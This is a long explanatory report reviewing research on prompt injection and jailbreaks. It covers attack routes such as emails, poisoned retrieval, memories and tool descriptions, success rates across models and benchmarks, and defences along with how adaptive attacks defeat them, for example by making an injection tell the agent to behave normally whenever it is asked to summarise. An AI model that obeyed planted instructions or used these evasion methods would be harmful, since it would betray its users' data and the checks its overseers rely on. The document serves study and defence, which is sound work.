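A test of outputs needs no access to a model's internals. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, which gave the formal definition mentioned earlier, turns it into a practical score by moving one small request around. Suppose the instruction is to summarise a letter, and the extra request is to name the colour of a clear sky. The experimenter puts the request first in the instruction and then in the letter, and checks each reply for the word "blue". The separation score is

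$$\text{separation} = \frac{\text{requests obeyed in the instruction but not in the data}}{\text{requests obeyed in the instruction}}$$

Suppose a model obeys 900 of 1,000 such requests when they are in the instruction, and 540 of those 900 when they are in the letter. It does not obey the other 360 in the letter, so its score is 360/900, or 40%. A perfect score is 100%. The score excludes the 100 requests that the model cannot or will not carry out even when they are in the instruction, so a weak model does not look safe merely because it fails to answer.

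Ye and colleagues cite this work as evidence of poor separation. They also cite two studies in which moving instructions from one role to another often left the output unchanged, and a third in which models trained to tell roles apart learned shortcuts such as using the text's position. All of this evidence is about model behavior, so it cannot show whether a model mistook the source of an instruction or identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. Ye and Dong disagree on this point.

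The score also counts ignoring any instruction in the data as correct, so a model that scores 100% would ignore the plumber's request about the gate even when Maria wanted it carried out.

### Routes into the context window

**Email** lets anyone who knows the user's address write to the model. The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Labs made public in June 2025. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. The victim did not have to open or click on anything.

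The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The instructions were worded as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI, so Microsoft's injection filter let them through. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, it put the most sensitive information it could see into the address of an image. Copilot should have removed outside links, but it failed to detect links written in one particular format. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the information out through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

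EchoLeak relied on several weaknesses besides the model's own mistake, and fixing any one of them would have stopped it. Systems with fewer safeguards are easier to attack. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes an August 2026 laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text took over an unprotected email summariser every time. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration of an attack through a calendar invitation, which could reveal a target's location and turn on a boiler.

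Many companies let a model search a collection of files and use the **retrieved documents** in its answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested attacks in which someone adds texts to the collection. One part of each planted text was written to match a chosen question, so that the search would find it, and another part was written to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. With five such texts per question in a collection of millions, the model gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. The planted texts can work by stating falsehoods rather than giving instructions, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still repeat them.

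**Stored memories** make an injection last. Some assistants save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant such a note in ChatGPT's app for Mac computers. The note contained an instruction to send everything the user typed, and every reply, to Rehberger's server. It stayed active in new conversations, even after the user had left the page. OpenAI closed the channel the app used to send the data.

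**Tool descriptions** are short texts, supplied by a tool's maker, from which an agent learns what the tool does. They enter the window before the user asks for anything. In April 2025 Invariant Labs, another security company, built a tool that added two numbers. Its description also included instructions to read the user's private access keys and pass them along with the numbers. The user saw a request to add two numbers. *MCPTox* (2025) put poisoned descriptions among 353 real tools from 45 servers, and o1-mini, by then an old OpenAI model, followed them 72.8% of the time.

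**Other agents** can pass on an injection. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) wrote an email that made an assistant copy the email's instructions into its replies. Assistants that received those replies did the same, so the instructions spread like a computer worm. The researchers tested this only in a closed system.

*Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers and finds that most still deal with prompt injection and tool hijacking, while corrupted memory and attacks that spread between agents are growing concerns. It adds that existing tests underrepresent attacks that unfold over a long time.

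### What is already on the open web

Web pages are the easiest route to study, because anyone can search an archive of them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and removed tutorials and news articles that only quoted them. This left injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections.

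People cannot see most of them. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments in the code, and many of the rest used tiny or colourless text. They were also repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of cases. The researchers sorted them by purpose, sometimes putting one injection in several categories:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output rubbish | 8,894 |
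| Keep AI systems away from personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Make AI bots reveal themselves | 3,096 |
| Override instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, a source or a job applicant | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of these hidden instructions are part of a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their text. The most common template is a request for a string of random numbers, which would be a nuisance to data collectors without harming anyone else.

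Few of the injections worked. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 of the pages to summarise, each in four formats. The models followed the injection 3.9% of the time when software had stripped the page down to plain text (8% for the smallest models) and 1.1% of the time when the page's code was left in, perhaps because the code showed that the text was hidden. In six cases a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, a pattern that Dong and colleagues also describe. These tests do not show what an agent would have done, because the summarisers had no tools to misuse.

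Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and pages that tried to keep AI systems out, including one that sent them to a second page of endless text. It also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments by individual site owners. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many there were. If they were as rare as the 13 data thefts in Khodayari and colleagues' survey, the increase could be a handful of pages.

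The same month, Forcepoint published a more pessimistic conclusion. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani concludes that criminals are actively using the technique. Of the ten live examples described, one was written to make AI agents send $5,000 through PayPal, another to steer them to a donation page, and others to delete files or obtain secret keys.

Several of the ten look more like jokes. One asks for a poem about corn, another wants the word "cows" scattered through the summary, and a third has a label that includes the words "AI funnies". The request for a secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest. The payment instructions are the most convincing sign of fraud, but Sewani does not report that any agent followed them.

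Sewani also takes the repeated wording as a sign of organised tools. But Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* points out that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Copying could explain the repetition just as well. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, one template that calls for a fixed phrase over and over appeared on 1,018 sites.

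These surveys probably miss the most careful attackers. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, a search for known phrases cannot find new ones, and a site can hide its injection from visitors that don't look like AI agents. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the company's own internet traffic data and did find disguised injections, some assembled only when the page loads. These are better evidence of deliberate attack than a joke in a page's code. None of the three web surveys traces an actual theft to a planted instruction, so they don't yet show how much attackers have gained.

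## How vulnerable current models are

Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages were crude, so their low success rate is weak evidence of how often skilled attackers would succeed. Developers and outside testers therefore test models by attacking them and publish an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal. A 2% rate may describe attacks that use a single message or attacks that search through hundreds, and the target may be a bare model or a finished product with filters.

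### One attempt or many

The formula for the 400 persuasion attempts applies to any number *k* of independent attempts, each with a chance *p* of success:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

This formula's predictions are usually too high. The best published figures for checking them come from system cards, the safety reports that developers release with their models. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the July 2026 card's results for several models on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The news site VentureBeat took the figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6 from its February 2026 card. Those figures are from a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen, with no added safeguards.

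| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Rate if independent | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

Rounding doesn't explain the gap. A true single-attempt rate between 0.15% and 0.25% would give Opus 5 a rate of 2.2% to 3.7% after 15 independent attempts.

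The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If *pᵢ* is the chance of success on task *i*, the average over *n* tasks after *k* attempts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

This rate is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average *p*, because many of the successes fall on tasks where an earlier attempt has already worked. The Gray Swan benchmark has 28 scenarios. Suppose Opus 5 were immune in 27 of them and attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time in the last one. The overall attack success rate would then be 0.2% for one attempt and 2.1% for 15, almost exactly the published figures.

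The figures for Opus 4.6 suggest a similar pattern. After 200 attempts, the measured success rate of 78.6% equals 11/14, and the 57.1% rate with safeguards on equals 8/14, so the test may have had only 14 tasks. If the model was immune in three of them and each attempt succeeded about 23% of the time in the other 11, the overall success rate would be 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. The real rates probably vary more between tasks, but extra attempts would still stop helping once the attacker had succeeded in every task where success was possible.

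The outcomes of repeated attacks are also related. Attacks with similar wording tend to fail together, which lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise that chance, even above what it would be if the attempts were independent.

Which success rate matters depends on the attack. The stranger who wanted Maria's invoice emailed 10,000 people once each, so the single-attempt rate applies. Only about 1,000 of those people would both have the email turn up in a search and let the assistant send mail without asking. If the assistant obeyed 5% of the time, the campaign would have 50 victims. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% it would have two, and at GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% it would have 31. These rates are averages over many attacks, so a stranger who could test the attacks beforehand and send only the most effective one could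 expect more victims.

### The same model in different settings

Opus 4.6's vulnerability also depended heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, it resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards, but when it operated a screen, attacks succeeded on most tasks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, dated June 26, 2026, shows a smaller gap between settings. The security vendor NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against injections through connectors, which link a model to outside services, but 0.910 against injections through function calls, which are requests a model makes to programs.

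Even the ranking of models can change from one test to another. The card for Opus 5 includes Anthropic's test of models that use a web browser. The table shows its results beside those from the Gray Swan benchmark. The two columns count success differently, so only the rankings are comparable.

| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Browser, without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% |
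| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 was the most vulnerable of the four models on the Gray Swan test and the least vulnerable on the browser-agent test. A buyer who chose Mythos 5 for a browser agent because of its Gray Swan score would have got a model that was successfully attacked about 30 times as often as Sonnet 5.

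The browser figures are for models that reason in writing before they act. Without this reasoning, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 17.8%, while the rate for Opus 5 rose slightly, to 4.30%. Written reasoning therefore does not reliably protect against injection, and it made Opus 4.8 much more vulnerable.

### Comparing developers

Developers rarely publish results that allow a fair comparison between companies, which requires the same attacks in the same settings. VentureBeat compared the safety documents available for models such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3. Anthropic had published injection results for four settings, with some results measured after 100 or 200 attempts. OpenAI had published one score, for known attacks in one setting, and Google had published no injection benchmark.

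The Gray Swan benchmark contains 1,130 attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a screen. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on an older benchmark.

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 safety benchmarks, including one for prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the best and worst injection results, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the result for Moonshot's Kimi. Schneier quotes the July figures below, except the one for Fable 5, which comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

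| Model | Developer | Breached within 15 attempts | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% | July 2026 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% | July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% | December 2026 |
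| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% | December 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% | December 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% | December 2026 |

Anthropic published the July figures in the card for its own new model and had helped build the test, which is a reason for caution. The tracker still supports the general picture. It placed Anthropic's models close behind the two from Google, and Gray Swan states that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Small differences among the top models are a poor basis for decisions, especially between July and December, since the attacks or test conditions may have changed.

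The gap between the top and the bottom is too large for such details to explain. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* notes that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, told TechCrunch that this matters to companies that host an open model themselves, because they need it to behave reasonably by default. These companies also have to supply any filters themselves.

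OpenAI's own tests ranked its three GPT-5.6 models in the reverse order from the Gray Swan benchmark, where Sol was the most robust and Luna by far the least. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, as of August 3, 2026, indirect injections succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, so the models were almost equal in OpenAI's tests. Both sets of figures may be correct for the attacks used, but neither shows which model would be safest in a new product.

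OpenAI also reported that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI had trained for this purpose, wrote the attacks. Attacks succeeded far more often when the hostile text arrived through a tool, as it does in email or web pages, so the 0.05% rate doesn't apply there.

In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

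### Jailbreaks under sustained attack

A model that resists instructions from third parties may still comply with harmful requests from its own user, so jailbreaks need separate figures. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested two Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests and found that fixed disguises almost never worked. A revised version adds Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026.

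An open model that would not refuse such work wrote the prompts for the other attacks. In the persuasion attack, it reworded each request once, using techniques like those collected by Zeng and colleagues, without receiving a reply. In repeated rewriting, it revised the prompt in response to each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams. In a tree search, it wrote several versions at once. A scoring model rated the replies, and the software dropped the weak versions and developed the promising ones for up to three rounds.

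| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Persuasion, one message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

A tree search can send many prompts, but the whole search counts as one attempt here. So the 5.02% for Fable 5 means that the search got a harmful answer to about one request in 20, not that one prompt in 20 worked. The row for repeated rewriting is the least reliable, because the researchers covered only 38 of the 55 kinds of harm for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5.

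Additional rounds helped tree searches against Fable 5 less than one might expect, since about half of the successful searches succeeded in the first round. The injection tests showed a similar pattern, with attacks succeeding quickly on some tasks and hardly ever on others.

Failure rates also vary widely by subject, which the averages don't show. Across tree search and persuasion attacks combined, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 26.7% of attacks about phishing and ransomware, and Fable 5.1 to none. But Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 45.6% of attacks about psychological manipulation. The operator of a counselling service would have reason to rank the models differently from the operator of a coding tool.

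### Who decides that an attack worked

The Italian study used a panel of five models from five companies to classify replies, and counted a jailbreak only if at least four labeled the reply harmful. The models differed widely in strictness. Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20.0% of the replies that reached the panel harmful, while GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% harmful.

The choice of threshold changes which model looks worst:

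| Votes needed out of five | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| Four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

These figures again pool tree search and persuasion. Fable 5 does best under every voting rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on the rule. Opus 4.8 would be slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one judge's vote were enough, and three times better if the judges had to be unanimous.

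The researchers read a small sample of the Fable 5.1 replies that all five judges had agreed on. Roughly a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark, then provided the requested content anyway. Many early experiments searched for refusal phrases, a method that would have counted some of these replies as safe.

A model can also score well by returning nothing. Fable 5 gave an empty response to 44% of the attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attacks that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often against Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%), so most of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from not replying. Empty responses do protect the model, but that protection could disappear in a version that replies more often, and they may annoy users with legitimate questions. Persuasion succeeded less often against Fable 5 even when it replied, at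 0.7% compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8.

Developers sometimes dispute that an attack worked at all. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the claim and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Both objections would be good ones if true, but Anthropic was judging its own product.

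FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, used a much stricter definition. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) counts only universal jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons or hacking. The testers combined published techniques into 1,500 attacks for each of four models, 1,000 at random and 500 with expert guidance. By July 2026 they had found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

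Finding a successful attack cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. The testers spent more than $14,200 on the other two models without finding any. Guided attacks produced more successes than random ones, including 385 of the 448 on Grok, but random attacks alone would have broken both Grok and Gemini.

The same model, Fable 5, produced 620 confirmed harmful answers in the Italian study. The two results are compatible, because an attacker who finds a prompt that works for one question may still have none that works for the next. The lack of a universal jailbreak is a serious obstacle for someone who wants help with a long and dangerous project, but it matters less to someone who needs a single answer.

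FAR.AI's attacks and the persuasion attack do not involve a long conversation either. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested closed models with single messages and with several turns, and the two methods ranked the models differently. A company that knows only how often single-message attacks succeed may therefore choose the wrong model for a chatbot that people talk to for an hour.

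### Is injection through browsers nearly solved?

With Auto Mode, a set of safeguards in some of Anthropic's products, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser test. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that Auto Mode checks the text Claude reads for injections and has a separate classifier review risky actions before Claude takes them. The 3.70% applies when a developer connects the model to a browser without these safeguards.

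Zero out of 129 is a good result but leaves room for failures. Suppose a share *q* of all browsing situations were vulnerable. The chance that a random sample of 129 contained none of them would be

$$(1-q)^{129}$$

When *q* is 2.3%, this is 5%, so by the usual statistical standard the test cannot rule out a rate as high as 2.3%. Maria's assistant might read hundreds of pages a month, though very few would contain an attack.

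The calculation also treats the scenarios as a random sample, but an attacker would look for whatever the test left out. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's contests, Andy Zou argues that benchmarks with predefined goals and attacks that don't adapt create a false sense of security. In an earlier contest, people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. The Decoder reported that 12.7% of their attempts succeeded on average and that every agent failed at least once in every category.

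Gray Swan held a newer contest for indirect injection, in which competitors had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and that every model failed at least once. One success per model is easy to reach with so many attempts, and the contest came before Opus 5. But it shows better than a fixed list of attacks what people will invent when they have something to gain. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that many published defences also failed once researchers adapted their attacks to them.

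Attacks also keep changing. Kolter warned in December 2026 that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. A benchmark built before this technique spread would not test for it. The mistake sounds like the role confusion that Ye and colleagues describe, although Kolter's remark is not a test of their theory.

A new model can be more vulnerable to some attacks than the one before it. Persuasion worked on 0.42% of requests with Fable 5 and on 7.63% with Fable 5.1, about 18 times as many. Part of that rise may be due to the attacker, since the researchers used a newer model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1 and did not rerun the old tests with it. But a stronger attacker cannot explain why the success rate of tree search on requests that endanger children fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. The update seems to have made the model more resistant to tree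 search on those requests but more vulnerable to persuasion.

Developers have reported setbacks too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model, in which the company says it changed where the models refuse high-risk requests after it had "observed regressions in jailbreak resistance". In the card for Claude Fable 5.2, from the same month, Mowshowitz noticed some slippage on safeguard measures but was not worried, because most of the scores remained very high. These setbacks show that a good result for one version cannot be assumed to hold for the next, but they concern jailbreaks and refusals, so they are not evidence that injection through browsers has become easier again.

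The headline overstates this evidence, but the improvement behind it is large. In Anthropic's browser test, the attack success rate before any safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in May 2026 to 3.70% for Opus 5 in July. Schneier thinks nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. His general claim is stronger than these tests can support, because they measure particular models and not what a different design might achieve.

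Better tests would let the attacker adapt and would change one condition at a time, so that any difference in the results had only one possible cause. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes such a method, based on an October study of 14 models. Applying it to Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 could help explain why their ranking reversed between the Gray Swan benchmark and the browser.

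## What defences can and cannot do

Developers can train a model to resist manipulation, change how outside text reaches it, monitor its inputs and internal activity, or restrict what the surrounding software lets it do. Defences of each kind stop some attacks that existed before them, but far fewer work against an attacker who studies the defence and adapts the attack.

### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested twelve published defences. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

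Existing kinds of attack were enough for the researchers to get past the defences. Their software proposed a batch of attacks, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best attacks to write the next batch. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest. The software succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the people, between them, succeeded in all of them.

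*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the same defences against five fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model working as an agent. The table shows these results beside those from the adaptive attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | User tasks finished under fixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.3% | | 44.5% |
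| Spotlighting | Marks off outside text with delimiters | 29.1% | Over 95% | 43.3% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 17.1% | Over 95% | 49.1% |
| PromptGuard | Scans outside text with a small classifier | 10.3% | Over 90% | 25.5% |
| PIGuard | Does the same with a different classifier | 3.3% | 71% | 33.8% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 3.9% | 76% to 95% | 37.7% |

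The two sets of tests used different models, so the gap between the columns does not measure the exact effect of adapting. The adaptive attackers also had plenty of computing power and, for some detectors, could see the detector's confidence score. The stranger who wants Maria's invoice gets no such feedback from her assistant, but could open an account with the same company and test emails there until one works.

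### Teaching a model whom to obey

The instruction hierarchy ranks sources, with the developer above the user and the user above tool results. Developers write examples in which two sources conflict, and train the model to follow the higher one. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising the idea, and notes that the hierarchy covers jailbreaks and attempts to extract a system prompt as well as prompt injection.

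*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary training data also teach a model to give the system role more weight, even without special examples, because in most recorded conversations the assistant does what the system prompt asks. This makes correct labelling a security requirement. If the software mistakenly puts an outsider's text under a system tag, a well-trained model will give that text more influence than a badly trained one would.

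*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models followed a user's request over a conflicting system instruction. In tests by He and colleagues, fixed injections succeeded 47.3% of the time against gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI trained on an instruction hierarchy, and a search that evolved its attacks hijacked 37 of 40 tasks. Leading models resist injection far better, but their published scores don't show how much of that resistance comes from hierarchy training.

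Ranking instructions also helps only when they visibly conflict. One attack that beat sandwiching presented the attacker's task as an access check that the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. An assistant that believed this would see no conflict.

### Training on known attacks

Developers can also collect successful attacks and train the model to ignore them, which is called adversarial training. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained this way, let through 2% of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. When an automated search adapted the attacks to the model, 96% succeeded. Circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal activity behind harmful replies, failed on every request when the attacker used reinforcement learning. Adversarial training has held up better for images, where a limit on how much the attacker can change the image gives developers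 a worst case to train on.

In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents retrained on more injection attacks ended up easier to hijack. The finding comes from a paper by He and colleagues, who compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained copies of the model on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by having them imitate safe behaviour. They then tested the copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks and recorded the most successful attack. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with a third attacker of their own, PIPETTE.

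| Model and training method | Hijacked after RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's | After PIPETTE's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four rows, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. Even the difference between 19 and 11 is not statistically significant by the usual standard in a simple comparison of two proportions. Both agents in the comparison were also trained, so it does not show that training made an agent worse than no training would have. PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and it produced the most robust agents, so more attacks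 are evidently not harmful in themselves.

He and colleagues attribute the problem to repetition. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for every success, so it reuses any trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both older attackers include a correction meant to encourage variety, but it acts on the wording rather than the trick. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their model could satisfy the correction by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

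To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. A second model scored how well the list explained attacks from an outside source, from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's list levelled off near 0.20, PISmith's stopped improving early, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. Nobody has checked the second model's scores against human judgment, and the researchers don't claim that repetition explains the whole gap.

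PIPETTE does better because it pays the attacker extra for a strategy that is new. With *s* equal to 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, and *E* for the grade, the bonus is

$$s\,(1-E)$$

A reworded copy of an old trick has an *E* near 1 and earns almost nothing.

The cost of attack training is that an agent may learn to give up whenever a document looks suspicious. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B finished only 15 of 97 ordinary tasks, down from 39. Reinforcement learning with a single score per task has a similar fault, since an agent that ignores the injection but abandons the task scores the same as one that obeys the attacker. He and colleagues therefore also score each token *y* that the agent writes:

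$$\log\frac{p(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{p(y \mid \text{told to obey it})}$$

Training makes tokens with a high score more likely. After this training, and when checking each action against the user's request, Qwen3-4B finished 63 of the 97 tasks, compared with 60 before training.

With PIPETTE in place, searches of about 250 attempts per task hijacked at most 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested this way. But the attacking model was small, and the same searches succeeded on at most 12.5% of tasks against a version of Meta-SecAlign, the defence that a stronger search had beaten 96% of the time. PIPETTE has not yet been tested against an attacker that strong.

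### Separate channels for instructions and data

Another approach is to format the input so that outside text looks different to the model. Delimiters are the simplest version, and they fail against text that imitates them. When He and colleagues used injections with forged chat tags, spotlighting, which marks outside text, let through 45.7%, compared with 46.2% with no defence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering that creates no hard boundary.

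StruQ puts instructions and data in separate fields and trains the model to obey only the instruction field. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning still got a chosen word into the reply in every test. It mostly did this by writing text that sounded like a system message, and role confusion would make a model fail in this way.

Segment embeddings add a list of numbers to every token's embedding to mark the privilege of its source, and an outsider cannot type that mark into an email. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that segment embeddings mainly changed how readily a model refused, and did less to help it choose correctly between conflicting instructions. ASIDE applies the same principle by rotating the embeddings of data. Both methods get the mark to the model reliably, but the model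 still has to learn how to use it. Both also require retraining, so a company that rents a closed model cannot add them.

Planted falsehoods, like those in PoisonedRAG, could still mislead a model that learned this perfectly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that such data can also corrupt what an agent does with its tools. For example, an assistant paying a roofer might copy the account number from a forged invoice.

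### Monitoring text and internal activity

A classifier can scan each email before it reaches the assistant and discard anything that looks like an injection. The user then also loses whatever they needed from the email, which is why agents protected by PromptGuard finished only 25.5% of their tasks under attack. The adaptive attackers got past such classifiers with text that looked routine, in one case presenting the deletion of a file as a company's normal procedure for rescheduling a meeting. A classifier without information about the company's procedures can block such text only by also blocking a lot of genuine office mail.

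Some monitors use a hidden test. DataSentinel has a model repeat a secret word while ignoring the email it is checking, and treats failure as a sign of injection. Attackers beat this test by redefining the user's task instead of replacing it. DataSentinel also raises the average time for an office task from 4.4 seconds to 43.8. MELON runs the agent a second time with a request to summarise what it has read, and raises an alarm if the same actions appear in both runs. An injection can avoid the alarm by telling the agent to behave normally if its task is to summarise, and injections of this kind succeeded 95% of the time.

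Filters of this kind are still worth having against careless attackers. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were copies of a few templates, which a classifier can learn to recognise. Fluent jailbreaks are harder to stop, as Pratap and colleagues found when they audited defences that inspect or alter the prompt.

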